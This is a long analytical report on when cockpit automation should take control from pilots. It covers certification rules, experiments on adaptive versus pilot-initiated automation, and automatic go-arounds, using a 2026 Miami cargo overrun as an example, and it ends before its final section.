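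The guidance on overriding the autopilot also reflects past accidents. An autopilot should disengage if a pilot applies significant force to the controls. A threshold of 25 pounds has proved suitable on some aircraft outside the approach, with higher forces for some approaches and landings. If the pilot pushes with less force, the automatic trim should not run in the opposite direction and leave the aircraft badly out of balance, as it did at Nagoya. However, this override is a problem for a system meant to help an unconscious pilot, because a body slumped over the controls can push as hard as a pilot trying to take control.

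The system must not cause hazardous loads or deviations, even when it malfunctions, but the rule lets the manufacturer assume that the pilot will begin to correct the problem within a reasonable time. A system that takes over because the pilot is not coping can't rely on that assumption. According to an older FAA policy document, the assumption comes from the agency's traditional practice of certifying autopilots as conveniences that reduce workload without relieving the crew of responsibility for the flight path.

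### Predictable to whom?

A second rule, eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, applies to nearly everything pilots use in the cockpit. Equipment behaviour that matters to the operation must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the design must let the crew intervene in a way appropriate to the task. EASA's European version has almost the same wording.

A takeover at a fixed speed meets the first requirement, since a pilot can learn the number. Whether a trigger based on an inferred state could meet it depends on who must predict what the system will do. An engineer with the recorded data can predict this exactly, but the pilot cannot see the data and may not know that their own heart rate has risen. The rule is about equipment that trained crews use, so it is natural to judge predictability from the pilot's point of view. The pilots whom Dorneich and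 colleagues consulted also judged it this way, and saw more risk in triggers they could not follow.

A manufacturer could strengthen its case with a display that shows the trigger approaching its threshold, as the speed scale shows a pilot how close the aircraft is to a stall, but the display would give an overloaded pilot one more thing to watch. The requirement on pilot intervention is easier to meet at height, where a disconnect button is enough, than in the last seconds before touchdown.

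### How often may it be wrong?

The system safety rule, 25.1309, limits how often a failure may occur according to its consequences. The revised text in the Federal Register (2024) defines the categories, and the FAA's guidance assigns them average probabilities per flight hour. The last column converts these to probabilities per approach, assuming that flights average two hours and end in one approach.

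| Effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Highest rate of false takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin or increase in workload | About 1 in 100,000 | 1 approach in 50,000 |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or so much workload that the crew cannot be relied on | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million |
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 500 million |

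The illustrative trigger, which fires wrongly once in 100,000 approaches, would be reliable enough if a false takeover had major effects. It would fire 50 times too often if the effects were hazardous, and 5,000 times too often if they were catastrophic. The same sensor could therefore be acceptable in a system that takes over the radio at 3,000 feet but not in one that takes the controls at 50 feet. Designers can switch a function off where an error would do most harm, as Airbus does with alpha floor below 100 feet on landing.

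The numbers are guidelines, and meeting them is not enough. The design must also ensure that no single failure is catastrophic, however unlikely. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. The manufacturer would then get no credit for a second sensor that shares a weakness with the first, which is stricter than the calculation above.

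It's less clear how the rule treats a wrong inference by equipment that is working normally. The guidance defines a failure as an event that stops a part from functioning as intended. By that definition, a heart monitor that correctly reports a pulse of 130 has not failed, and neither has a program that processes the number as its designers specified, even if the resulting inference is wrong. But the definition of a "failure condition" includes those caused by errors in requirements and design, and the rule separately requires systems to perform as intended in the conditions the aircraft will meet. A manufacturer would therefore probably have to account for wrong inferences. It would be odd to treat a false takeover as less serious because all the components were working normally, as they were at Bilbao.

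A missed takeover leaves the aircraft no worse off than today's airliners if the system is an extra and the crew flies as it would without it. This is no longer true once an airline relies on the system, for example to justify having fewer pilots. If the monitor then silently stopped working, that would be a latent failure, one that nobody notices until something else goes wrong. The rule requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures, or shorten the time they stay hidden, unless the system would meet the main targets even with the fault present.

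### If the takeover ends in a landing

The autoland criteria would apply to the landing, not to the decision to take over. They cover how accurately the aircraft must touch down, what it must do after a fault, and what the crew must be able to see. An adaptive system would also need the conditions that autoland requires, including a suitable runway, wind within limits, and the gear and flaps set. If it took over at 300 feet from a pilot who had been planning to land by hand, all of these conditions might be missing.

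According to the FAA's 2014 guidance, the autoland criteria then in force included a provision that, with the autopilot engaged, it should not be possible to change the flight path except by starting an automatic go-around. The FAA still considered a brief speed protection that leaves the glideslope and then returns to it consistent with that provision. A system that judged the crew overloaded during an automatic landing would therefore have few options beyond letting the landing continue or going around.

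None of these rules bans adaptive takeover, but together they make it hard to prove safe, and much harder as the aircraft gets lower. Where existing standards do not fit a new function, the FAA can write special conditions for it, as it has for Airbus's high-angle protection and alpha floor.

### Why a fixed rule is easier to approve

An engineer can state the requirement for a simple protection in one sentence, such as "add thrust if speed stays below a certain limit for a certain time." Testers can then try speeds on either side of the limit and disable the sensors one by one. In its guidance on 25.1309, the FAA accepts exhaustive testing and direct inspection for simple systems that perform a limited number of functions and have few connections to others. For complex systems, it acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible and looks instead for *development assurance*, a disciplined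 process for finding and correcting errors in a system's requirements, design and construction. The process is more rigorous where a malfunction would be more dangerous.

Development assurance assumes that someone can write a correct requirement. "Take over when the pilot is overloaded" is difficult to verify because no instrument measures overload the way a reference gauge measures airspeed. Researchers can ask people how hard they are working, observe their mistakes or record their heartbeats, but these methods can give conflicting results. If a program learns to recognize overload from examples, the choice of examples and the labels people gave them are in effect part of the requirement.

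Testing alone cannot show that a trigger is reliable enough. If a system makes no false takeovers in *n* approaches, we can be 95 percent confident that its true false-takeover rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, a manufacturer would need 300,000 approaches without a false takeover. Showing that the system meets the hazardous target would take 15 million. Autoland wins approval with about 100 test approaches because engineers can simulate many thousands more from good models of wind, radio beams and component failures, but nobody has an equally good model of pilots.

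A manufacturer could gather much of this evidence by installing the monitor on airliners without connecting it to the controls, and recording when it would have acted. A group of airlines that flies a million approaches a year would reach 300,000 in under four months. This would measure false alarms well but reveal almost nothing about missed cases, because at one real case in 10 million approaches, the group would wait ten years on average to see one. Evidence about missed cases would have to come from simulator tests, in which volunteers pretend to be incapacitated or are deliberately overloaded.

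A fixed rule and a trained program whose settings no longer change are both deterministic, meaning that the same signals always produce the same answer. The advantage of the fixed rule is that people can say beforehand which situations will trigger it and check that those are the right ones.

### Systems that learn, and systems that monitor the crew

A program that kept learning in service would lose even that determinism, since a year later it would no longer be the system the regulator approved. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for the safety of artificial intelligence distinguishes "learned" systems, which finish training before they enter service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing afterwards, and treats them as needing different methods of assurance.

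In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of artificial intelligence in aviation. The proposal covers machine learning from data, and adds guidance on human factors and ethics to the technical assurance. It offers manufacturers of such systems a possible route to approval, but they would have to produce evidence about the training data and about how people will understand the output, which a rule with a fixed speed limit doesn't require.

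Regulators have paid less specific attention to crew monitoring. As of summer 2026, the US rules on flight guidance and crew interfaces mentioned neither learning systems nor sensors that monitor the pilot. In Europe, the subject has come up mainly in proposals to fly with fewer pilots. A 2025 study of such operations for EASA listed pilot incapacitation among the unresolved risks.

An estimate of the pilot's state would be much easier to approve if it were used only to prompt the pilot. A wrong prompt would usually have minor effects, and the FAA's guidance permits failures in that category as often as once in 1,000 flight hours. The takeover could then depend on a sign that is simpler to define and test, such as several unanswered prompts. This would work better for a pilot who has lost consciousness at cruising altitude than for one who is too overloaded to answer at 500 feet.

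## Do crews perform better when the pilot or the machine starts the change?

The few experiments that have directly compared machine-initiated and user-initiated automation generally found little difference in performance. Most of them used students and simplified tasks. Workload did differ, but which arrangement had the lower workload depended on what triggered the change and how much effort it took to ask for help.

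### A brain signal against a button

The closest comparison is a 2006 study, *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, in which Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues gave university students computer tasks that resemble a pilot's work. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on cross hairs. At the same time, they switched eight pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons, and watched four gauges for faults that an automatic system had failed to correct. The joystick task could switch between manual and automatic control.

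In one experiment, a computer switched a joystick task between the student and itself according to the student's brain waves. Every two seconds, it calculated the engagement index (the strength of the fast waves relative to the slow ones) over the previous 20 seconds and compared it with the student's average during practice. It gave the student the task when engagement was low and took over when engagement was high. In a separate experiment, students pressed the space bar whenever they wanted help, and the computer did the joystick task for ten seconds.

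Each experiment also had a *yoked* group, in which each student received the same schedule of switches as a partner in the main group but had no influence over it. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of getting help from the effect of controlling it. Each experiment had 40 students, four of whom Bailey and colleagues excluded for doing the tasks too poorly. The students practised for 20 minutes and then worked for three 15-minute periods.

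| | Brain signal | Yoked to brain signal | Button | Yoked to button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
| Faults detected | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Gauge readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Workload, out of 100 | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

Students in the brain-signal group rated their workload about 20 percent lower than those in the button group, the only statistically significant difference between the two groups. The button group also rated its workload 13 points higher than its yoked partners did and managed the fuel worse, although both groups had the same help at the same moments. Bailey and colleagues concluded that asking for help is an extra task, because people have to monitor their own performance to know when they need it.

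The yoked groups' results also weaken the case for the brain signal. Students who followed somebody else's schedule did about as well on all the tasks as students whose own brain waves controlled the switching, and their workload was not significantly higher. The low workload in the brain-signal group therefore seems to come from not having to press anything, and a simple timer might have worked as well. The one exception was among students whose questionnaire answers suggested they trusted automation too readily. In this group, those on somebody else's schedule recalled fewer gauge readings, while those with the brain-based system recalled about as many as everyone else. This suggests that brain-based timing helped some people keep track of the whole display.

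Each press of the button automated the joystick task for only ten seconds, whereas a pilot can engage an autopilot once and keep it on for as long as it is wanted. Most students in the button group had the task automated for only about 7 percent of the time (189 seconds out of 45 minutes, or 19 presses). Bailey and colleagues acknowledged that a longer period, or one that the user could set, might have suited people better. The experiment therefore shows that repeated requests are tiring, but it is weaker evidence about a single request on an approach.

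Students who pressed the button more often steered worse and reported more workload. Bailey and colleagues thought the pressing had distracted the students. It is just as likely that students who were steering badly pressed more often because they needed help.

The groups were too small to show that the two arrangements are equally good. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

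*n* ≈ 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

where *s* is the usual spread between people and *d* is the difference to detect. The joystick errors had a spread of about 14.1 and the two main groups differed by 3.8, so a reliable test would have needed about 220 people in each group instead of 18. A real difference of 11 percent in steering could easily have gone unnoticed.

### When automatic help is more stressful

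Sauer and colleagues found a different pattern of workload in a 2012 experiment that Jessica Johnson discusses in her meta-analysis of adaptive automation. After three hours of training, thirty-six people ran a simulated industrial process for four hours, partly in quiet and partly in loud noise to cause stress. The level of automation changed after certain events for some participants and when performance dropped for others, while the rest chose the level themselves.

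None of the three arrangements clearly improved performance. People who chose the level of automation themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. Those whose automation responded to poor performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups. Johnson suggests that people may worry about "being taken over" when they falter, and that a system that steps in after a small mistake may annoy someone who was about to correct it.

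The results are compatible with those of Bailey and colleagues. Requesting help every few minutes, ten seconds at a time, is more demanding than occasionally choosing a setting in a slow industrial process. Users also have no obvious reason to feel criticised when a brain signal triggers the change, but they do when an error triggers it. On an approach, a system that took the controls because the pilot had drifted off the glideslope would be closer to the stressful, error-triggered arrangement, and the pilot would have to cope with a feeling of failure and an unexpected change at once.

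People sometimes choose to use automation. In the same type of simulation, Sauer's group let 60 people choose the automation level freely, prompted them to choose, or required them to choose. All three arrangements reduced the harm noise did, partly because people chose high levels of automation. The students in the button experiment, by contrast, mostly controlled the joystick themselves despite their heavy workload.

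In 2012, Kidwell and colleagues also found some benefits of choice when people supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles and analysed the images the vehicles sent back. The participants either set the level of automation themselves or worked with a system that changed it according to their performance. Setting it themselves increased their workload, as in the experiment by Bailey and colleagues, but they also detected changes better and were more confident in their decisions.

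Gloria Calhoun, who has worked on such vehicle experiments for years, favours user-initiated automation. In *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (2022), she calls it the forefront of teamwork between people and machines. The experiments by Sauer and Kidwell partly support this view, especially on confidence and active involvement, but the extra workload is a drawback if the user has to make many choices.

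Letting people adjust a system does not always improve how they use it, either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, people who could choose how much information an automated adviser gave them used its advice no more accurately than people with a fixed setting. That choice concerned information rather than control, but the result is a reason not to assume that flexibility always helps.

### Does the trigger find the right moment?

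The argument for adaptive automation depends on timing, because the machine is supposed to help when the person needs it. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) tested this with people supervising several unmanned aircraft. The level of automation changed with participants' performance in one group, and on a time schedule, regardless of their performance, in the other.

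The two groups performed about equally well, although the performance-based system changed levels significantly more often and so interrupted its users more. Ruff and colleagues suspected that the benefits reported earlier for adaptive automation might have come simply from the change of level, which can renew a person's attention. They recommended a follow-up with yoked partners because their two groups had received different numbers of changes.

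The early brain-signal research has a related weakness. A 1995 evaluation for NASA tested three versions of the engagement index on people doing a joystick task, and later experiments reported better steering with the best of these systems. However, Bailey and colleagues point out that Freeman and colleagues had compared it with a reversed version of the same system, which pushed engagement towards extremes. The comparison shows that the signal contains some information, but not that the system is better than ordinary automation.

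In 2000, Prinzel and colleagues made a more practical comparison and found that people steered about 15 percent better with the brain-based system than with purely manual control. But only the people with the system had breaks from steering, and those breaks might have produced the gain regardless of who or what timed them.

Automating at the right time also cannot make up for automating the wrong task. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* reports that in earlier studies, who controls the changes and which function the machine takes over had separate effects. An experiment that changes both at once therefore cannot show which one mattered.

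Taylor's simulated ground vehicle had two kinds of aid, a sound that marked map changes and automatic driving. Taylor (2012), in *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment*, found that performance fell with both aids when they switched on and off with the difficulty of the task. *What to Automate* reports that the sound reduced workload, while adaptive driving increased it.

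The sound improved performance overall but made people feel more hurried and work harder, presumably because each beep needed a response. Automatic driving appeared to disengage them from the task. Participants couldn't choose when to use either aid, so the experiment compares adaptive automation with static automation, not with automation that the user starts. It is relevant to airliners because low workload and good performance don't always go together; for example, a pilot who has stopped monitoring the speed may report low workload.

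### Giving a task back on purpose

The strongest experimental case for adaptive automation comes from a system that returns work to people. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people steer and manage fuel in a simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants had to notice when that system failed, and at first they were poor at it. Halfway through the second of three 30-minute sessions, the computer gave some of them the engine task for ten minutes and then took it back.

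After a period of doing the task by hand, participants detected significantly more automation failures than people for whom the task had stayed automatic throughout. They improved whether the computer returned the task to everyone in a group at a set time or only to people who had been monitoring badly, so measuring each person's performance was not essential. Doing the task by hand probably reminded people how the gauges behaved, which made later faults easier to see.

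In *The Effects of Adaptive Automation on Pilots’ Flight Control Performance*, Lyu, Li and Lee tested a similar idea in 2023 in a setting closer to a real cockpit, a simulator of a small single-engined Cessna 172. The participants were 26 university students, whom the paper also calls student pilots. Each made two flights between Hong Kong and Guangzhou. In one, the autopilot flew the whole cruise. In the other, it switched off after 10 and 30 minutes, and the student flew by hand for two minutes each time. The engine failed after 42 minutes in both flights. The students did not know beforehand whether or when the autopilot would switch off or the engine would fail.

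After the engine failure, the students had to keep the aircraft as level as possible while it glided down. Those flights with the earlier spells of hand-flying went somewhat better:

| During the glide | Autopilot throughout | With two spells of hand-flying | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pitch, degrees | 6.9 | 5.8 | 0.20 |
| Average bank, degrees | 9.2 | 6.4 | 0.04 |
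| Variation in pitch | 115 | 59 | 0.03 |
| Variation in bank | 251 | 127 | 0.04 |

The students also looked at their instruments more often. During the cruise, they glanced at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, 139 times instead of 61, and at the altimeter 73 times instead of 34. These counts exclude hand-flying, so the students were monitoring more actively even while the autopilot was on.

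The evidence on flying is weaker than the evidence on looking. A conservative correction for running four tests requires a p-value below about 0.0125 for each, and none of the four results meets that threshold. Level flight is also an incomplete measure of how well a pilot handles an engine failure. A pilot without power has to hold a good gliding speed and turn towards somewhere to land, and this measure would have counted a necessary turn against the pilot.

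Lyu and colleagues compared the timed handbacks only with an autopilot that stayed on, not with pilots who decided for themselves to fly by hand for a few minutes. If the benefit comes from practice and renewed attention, a pilot's own decision or an airline's rule could provide it just as well. Copying the experiment's timing on an approach would also be unwise. Two minutes of hand-flying in a quiet cruise leaves room for mistakes, but an aircraft at 1,000 feet would land in less time than that.

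### What do the studies show together?

A meta-analysis can detect differences that are too small for any one experiment, if it combines experiments that ask the same question. Jessica Johnson pooled 35 studies and expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of the usual spread between people:

| Outcome | Average improvement | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
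| Safety and response to failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

An improvement of 0.35 means that a typical person with the changing automation does better than about 64 percent of people without it. For workload, the figure is about 69 percent. Trust also improved, by about 0.40, but the results varied more between studies. "Safety" here mostly means noticing critical events and recovering from failures in a laboratory, because such experiments don't measure accident rates.

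These figures support changing the level of automation during a task, but they are weak evidence about who should change it. Johnson counted both system-initiated and user-initiated switching as adaptive, and compared the combined group with static automation or manual work. An experiment in which people chose every change could therefore raise the average for "adaptive" automation.

Johnson also reports that triggers based on the person's state gave the largest gains, while triggers based on performance gave the smallest and least consistent. This fits the anxiety that Sauer and colleagues observed. But the paper does not list the 35 studies, so readers cannot check which experiments produced the pattern or recalculate the averages. It is best treated as moderate evidence that flexible automation can help, and it does not settle whether the pilot or the machine should start the change.

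### Closer to the cockpit

Experiments with real pilots are harder to arrange, and some aviation studies of adaptive automation do not transfer a flying task between pilot and machine. Vogl and colleagues began with 2,555 search results and read 133 papers in full. Most of the 133 reviewed other work or proposed a design, and only 13 applied what the reviewers counted as adaptive automation in aviation. Those 13 included a holographic checklist and a display that predicts the aircraft's path, neither of which takes over the controls.

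In one of the more encouraging studies in that group, Aricò and colleagues (2016) estimated air traffic controllers' workload from brain signals and switched on extra automation when it was high. According to Vogl and colleagues, this reduced workload and improved performance. Controllers face sudden peaks of work, as pilots do, but a badly timed change is easier for them to handle because their screens can change without moving an aircraft.

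*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that adapts its guidance to a pilot's brain activity. Eight licensed pilots worked through part of a preflight checklist in a virtual-reality cockpit of a Black Hawk helicopter. Five flew fixed-wing aircraft for recreation, two were fighter pilots and flight instructors, and one flew Black Hawks. Sensors on the forehead used near-infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen, and a program used these measurements to classify working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, overloaded or at a good level.

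A language model then chose whether to show a ghostly hand pointing to the next switch, speak an instruction, display text, or combine these. It gave overloaded pilots less information and underloaded pilots more. Each pilot also did the checklist with randomly chosen guidance and, separately, with only error alerts.

The results were mixed:

- Working memory was at a good level more often with adaptive guidance than with random guidance or none.
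- Attention did not differ.
- Perception was at a good level more often with adaptive guidance than with none, but random guidance did better still.
- Pilots made about a third fewer errors with no guidance than with adaptive guidance.
- Completion times did not differ significantly, although the paper's abstract reports a reduction.

The improvement in working memory is less impressive than it sounds, because the program that guided the system was also used to measure its success. The program produced ten readings a second, so the very strong statistical results probably reflect thousands of closely related readings from a few people. Errors are a more independent measure, and pilots made fewer of them with the plain checklist. Wen and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have made pilots complacent.

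Pilots nevertheless liked parts of the system. Some of the 13 people interviewed praised it for giving the next step at the right moment without irrelevant detail. While designing it, Wen and colleagues consulted three aviation experts, who wanted a flexible safety assistant rather than a rigid set of commands. These opinions are about guidance on the ground, and nobody measured whether the same pilots would prefer to start a change in the aircraft's control themselves or leave it to the machine.

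The evidence on which arrangement airline crews prefer is even thinner. Pilots who judged storyboards by Dorneich and colleagues accepted simple rules more readily than obscure ones, but they were rating only descriptions. In the laboratory experiments, people who controlled the automation tended to feel more confident, though greater confidence does not necessarily mean better flying. A pilot may also need a different arrangement in an emergency from the one they prefer on an ordinary day.

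### From a laboratory game to final approach

Students learn a simplified joystick task in 20 minutes, while airline pilots have practised for years and share the work with another trained person. A task that overloads a student may hardly strain an experienced captain. A pilot probably also needs less attention to press a familiar autopilot button than a student needs to decide whether to press a new key. For both reasons, the experiments may exaggerate the benefit of automation that starts on its own.

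The experiments are also biased because, to get enough data in an hour, experimenters make automation fail far more often than it does on an airliner. In the experiment with the button, the system that corrected the gauges missed either 10 or 35 percent of the faults. Students caught 91 percent of the missed faults when the system missed 35 percent, but only 80 percent when it missed 10 percent. Vogl and colleagues describe a simulated lunar landing from 2014 in which people also detected failures better when failures were frequent, whatever the level of automation.

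An airliner's automation may work correctly for thousands of hours between serious faults, so pilots in service could be much worse at detecting faults than either group of students. The three pilots approaching Amsterdam in 2009 took too long to notice their falling speed after the autothrottle failed. A short trial can make machine-initiated automation look safe because its users still expect it to malfunction. The same applies to automation that the pilot starts and then stops watching.

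None of the comparisons described here had airline crews fly the same approach with pilot-initiated and machine-initiated changes of control. A good test would do that in a full simulator, with a late change of runway or a sudden tailwind. It would include a yoked group that received the changes without controlling them. Besides average workload, it would record whether the aircraft was stable at 1,000 feet, whether the crew went around when it should have, and whether both pilots knew which mode was active.

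Such a test would need many approaches. Suppose that 10 percent of approaches were unstable with one arrangement and 5 percent with the other. Researchers would need about 430 approaches with each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If each crew flew ten, each arrangement would need at least 43 crews, and more in practice because approaches by the same crew tend to be similar. Crashes are far too rare to compare this way.

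### Could these results have shaped today's airliners?

The research came too late to have had much influence on how work is divided in the cockpit. Airliners were already landing automatically with passengers in the 1960s, and the Airbus A320 entered service with alpha floor in 1988. In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet reliably shown the benefits of adaptive automation. The comparison between the brain signal and the button came in 2006, when that division was already well established.

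The experiments could have influenced newer aircraft, but their results would have given manufacturers no strong reason to prefer either approach. The workload ratings of Bailey and colleagues alone might have led a designer to add more machine-initiated help, while the anxiety in the experiment by Sauer and colleagues might have led a designer to avoid it, at least if poor flying was the trigger. Neither experiment found a clear gain in performance, so manufacturers had little reason to take on the difficulty of certifying a system that monitors the pilot's state.

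The design of today's airliners is therefore consistent with some of the evidence, but was not based on it. The match is also only partial, because the experiments mostly tested triggers that airliners lack, such as brain waves and declining performance. None compared having the pilot add thrust at low speed with having a system such as alpha floor add it automatically.

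## Should the aircraft be able to start a go-around?

The go-around has the best case of any change a machine might start on an ordinary approach. The aircraft already measures most of what the stabilised-approach check covers. Airlines' written rules require a go-around if an approach fails the check, but crews usually land anyway.

Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, reported that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches were unstable and that crews continued 95 to 97 percent of those to a landing. These figures rest largely on studies from around 2011 and earlier, so current rates may differ.

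Blajev and Curtis also estimate that going around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents. They multiply 65 percent, the share of accidents that happen in approach and landing, by 83 percent. But their summary gives 83 percent as the share of runway excursions (landings that run off the end or side of the runway) that could be avoided, and excursions are only one kind of landing accident. Excursions made up 33 percent of accidents, so the same reasoning gives 0.33 × 0.83, or 27 percent. Blajev and Curtis do cite another analysis, which found that more than 80 percent of all approach and landing accidents could be avoided, but they concede that such studies are somewhat subjective. Even 27 percent would make going around one of the most valuable decisions a crew can make.

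The project surveyed 2,340 pilots about recent unstable approaches to find out why crews continue them. Pilots did not consider the criteria realistic, and they underestimated the risk of landing. Their managers seemed uninterested, since only 164 of 880 visits to the managers' survey led to a completed form, although people abandon online surveys for many reasons.

In August 2026, the CAA's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) warned British operators that more crews were landing from unstable approaches, but it did not give the size of the increase. Its data from 2024 and 2025 indicate that an adverse event is 80 to 100 times more likely when a crew continues an unstable approach. Most of these events are hard landings, landings too far along the runway, and tail strikes. Weather may account for part of that ratio, because the gusts that upset an approach can also spoil the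 landing. AIN (2026) points out that crews have been reluctant to go around for decades.

### How a go-around starts now

On a Boeing, the pilot presses a go-around switch on the thrust levers. On an Airbus, the pilot pushes the levers fully forward with the flaps at least one stage out. What follows is broadly similar:

1. Thrust increases. On many Boeings with the autothrottle armed, one press gives enough for a climb of roughly 2,000 feet a minute, and a second press gives full go-around thrust.
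2. The flight director shows the pilot how far to raise the nose, and then how to hold a safe climbing speed. If the autopilot is on and the aircraft type allows it, the autopilot flies this.
3. The aircraft holds its track over the ground or follows the published route away from the runway.
4. The pilots bring the flaps up a stage and retract the landing gear.

Airline manuals call a go-around "automatic" when the autopilot flies it, but a pilot still has to start it. A system that could start one itself could also carry out the first three steps. With all engines running, the aircraft could then climb even if the pilots did nothing, because certification rules require a climb gradient of at least 3.2 percent with the gear down and landing flaps set. The corresponding requirement for a failed engine is based on the crew having retracted the gear and some of the flaps, so with an engine out,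 a go-around started by the system would need the pilots' help almost at once.

Hand-flown approaches are another difficulty, because the machine would have to either engage the autopilot as well or add thrust and leave a surprised pilot to fly a manoeuvre they had not chosen.

Crews typically learn that either pilot can call a go-around until the thrust reversers deploy, according to Premium on Safety (2020). The automatic functions may stop working sooner. The 777's go-around switches are disabled at touchdown, as the crew at Munich found, while the A320's go-around mode remains available for 30 seconds on the ground.

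### Systems that advise and stop there

Some airliners carry equipment that monitors the approach and calls out problems. Honeywell's SmartLanding, for example, checks the speed, flap setting and descent path, and announces "too fast", "too high" or "unstable". It can also announce a long landing if the aircraft floats too far along the runway. Runway overrun alerting systems, such as Airbus's, predict where the aircraft will stop. In each case, the crew decides whether to go around.

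Blajev and Curtis wrote that alerts of this kind "could be the single most effective way" to improve the decision. They thank Honeywell and Airbus, which sell such alerts, among other contributors, but the recommendation makes sense on its merits. An alert applies the same limits to every approach, and a junior pilot doesn't have to challenge a captain on a matter of opinion.

But a captain can ignore an alert. On September 24, 2025, a United Express flight landed in heavy rain at Roanoke, Virginia, after the first officer had twice called for a go-around. The plane ran off the runway into a bed of crushable material built to stop aircraft, and none of the 53 people on board was hurt, AVweb reported. The first officer's calls did not change the captain's mind, and a recorded voice might not have either.

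### A go-around begun with 930 feet left

On September 6, 2026, a Boeing 767 cargo aircraft flying for Amazon overran a runway at Miami and hit two vehicles. Five people on the ground died and three were seriously injured. The two pilots had minor injuries. The timeline below uses preliminary recorder data from the NTSB's *Runway Overrun of 21 Air Flight 7598* (2026). Investigators had not precisely synchronised the voice and data recorders, so times may be off by about a second.

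| Time from touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 71 seconds before | One pilot calls for flaps 20. The other warns that they are too fast, and keeps commenting on the speed |
| 52 seconds before | The autopilot disconnects |
| 41 seconds before | Automatic callout of "one thousand" |
| 33 seconds before | First "sink rate" alert |
| 27 seconds before | Callout of "five hundred", then another "sink rate" alert |
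| 17 seconds before | "Too low terrain", four times |
| 10 seconds before | A pilot calls for flaps 30 |
| 7 seconds after | The brakes go on at 146 knots |
| About 15 seconds after | A pilot calls for a go-around. The brakes come off and thrust increases, at 120 knots |
| 19 seconds after | The thrust levers return to idle and the brakes go on again |
| 21 seconds after | The aircraft leaves the paved surface |

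The aircraft descended from 1,000 feet to 500 in 14 seconds, or about 2,100 feet a minute, three times the normal rate. According to *Publicado el iforme preliminar sobre el accidente del Boeing 767 de carga* (Wicho, 2026), a summary of the investigators' preliminary report, the captain was flying and did not answer the first officer's warnings. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway at about 105 feet and 177 knots, where a 767 would typically be at 50 feet and 145 knots. It touched down about 3,750 feet past that point.

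The captain tried to abandon the landing with only 930 feet of pavement left, as Skores and Muntean (2026), in *Amazon Air cargo plane flew past nearly half of Miami runway*, reported. At 120 knots, an aircraft covers 203 feet a second, so the runway would last

930 ÷ 203 = 4.6 seconds

Engines can take up to eight seconds to go from idle to go-around thrust, and the aircraft also had to regain speed before it could fly, so the go-around attempt had almost no chance of succeeding. The crew gave it up after four seconds, and the aircraft left the runway at 113 knots. It came to rest 366 metres beyond the end of the runway, according to *US-Ermittler legen Zwischenbericht zu Landeunfall in Miami vor* (2026).

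### What could an automatic system have known?

At 500 feet, 27 seconds before touchdown, the aircraft's own sensors could have shown that it was too fast and descending much too steeply, and that the crew had not yet selected the final flap setting. Any ordinary set of criteria would have required a go-around. The speed and flap setting may also have triggered the "too low terrain" alerts, which common terrain warning systems give when an aircraft is low and fast without landing flaps.

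A computer could also have estimated the tailwind by comparing airspeed with ground speed. Wicho notes that the controller never told the crew about the tailwind, although the investigators have not said whether it mattered.

The sensors could not have shown why the captain continued, and the investigators have published no explanation. On another flight, the captain might have a good reason. The CAA accepts that a commander may land from an unstable approach if a specific hazard, such as a fault in the aircraft or another aircraft out of its normal position, makes going around riskier than landing. A system could detect some faults, but it would not necessarily detect smoke in the cabin, a controller's instruction or a thunderstorm on the route out. The crew could set the system beforehand not to go around, for example with a "land regardless" switch, but they would have little time to find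 the switch if a hazard appeared at 400 feet.

After touchdown, the machine's information became worse. Wicho reports that the sensor that detects whether the aircraft is on the ground alternated between "air" and "ground" for about seven seconds. By the time it settled on "ground", 2,730 feet of runway remained. The brakes went on at around the same time, at 146 knots, or 75 metres per second. Stopping in that distance, 832 metres, would have required a deceleration of

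75² ÷ (2 × 832) = 3.4 metres per second squared

This is somewhat more than the A320's medium autobrake setting, but probably achievable on a dry runway with the ground spoilers up, so stopping may still have been the better choice at that moment. But the spoilers and reversers never deployed. Corry (2026) explains in *NTSB reveals Air Boeing 767 crew attempted go-around before over-running Miami runway* that both of a 767's main landing gears have to be down before armed spoilers rise automatically or the reversers can open.

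An automated system choosing between stopping and going around would have had to predict whether the spoilers would rise, using a sensor whose reading kept changing. Even the recorder data leave the touchdown sequence in doubt. In the investigators' September update, the right main gear touched down first and the left followed 11 seconds later, but in their preliminary report the left touched down first and the right followed only 70 feet further on. An automatic go-around would have been far easier to justify at 500 feet than on the runway, and its designers might well disable it close to the ground.

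### How many more go-arounds would there be?

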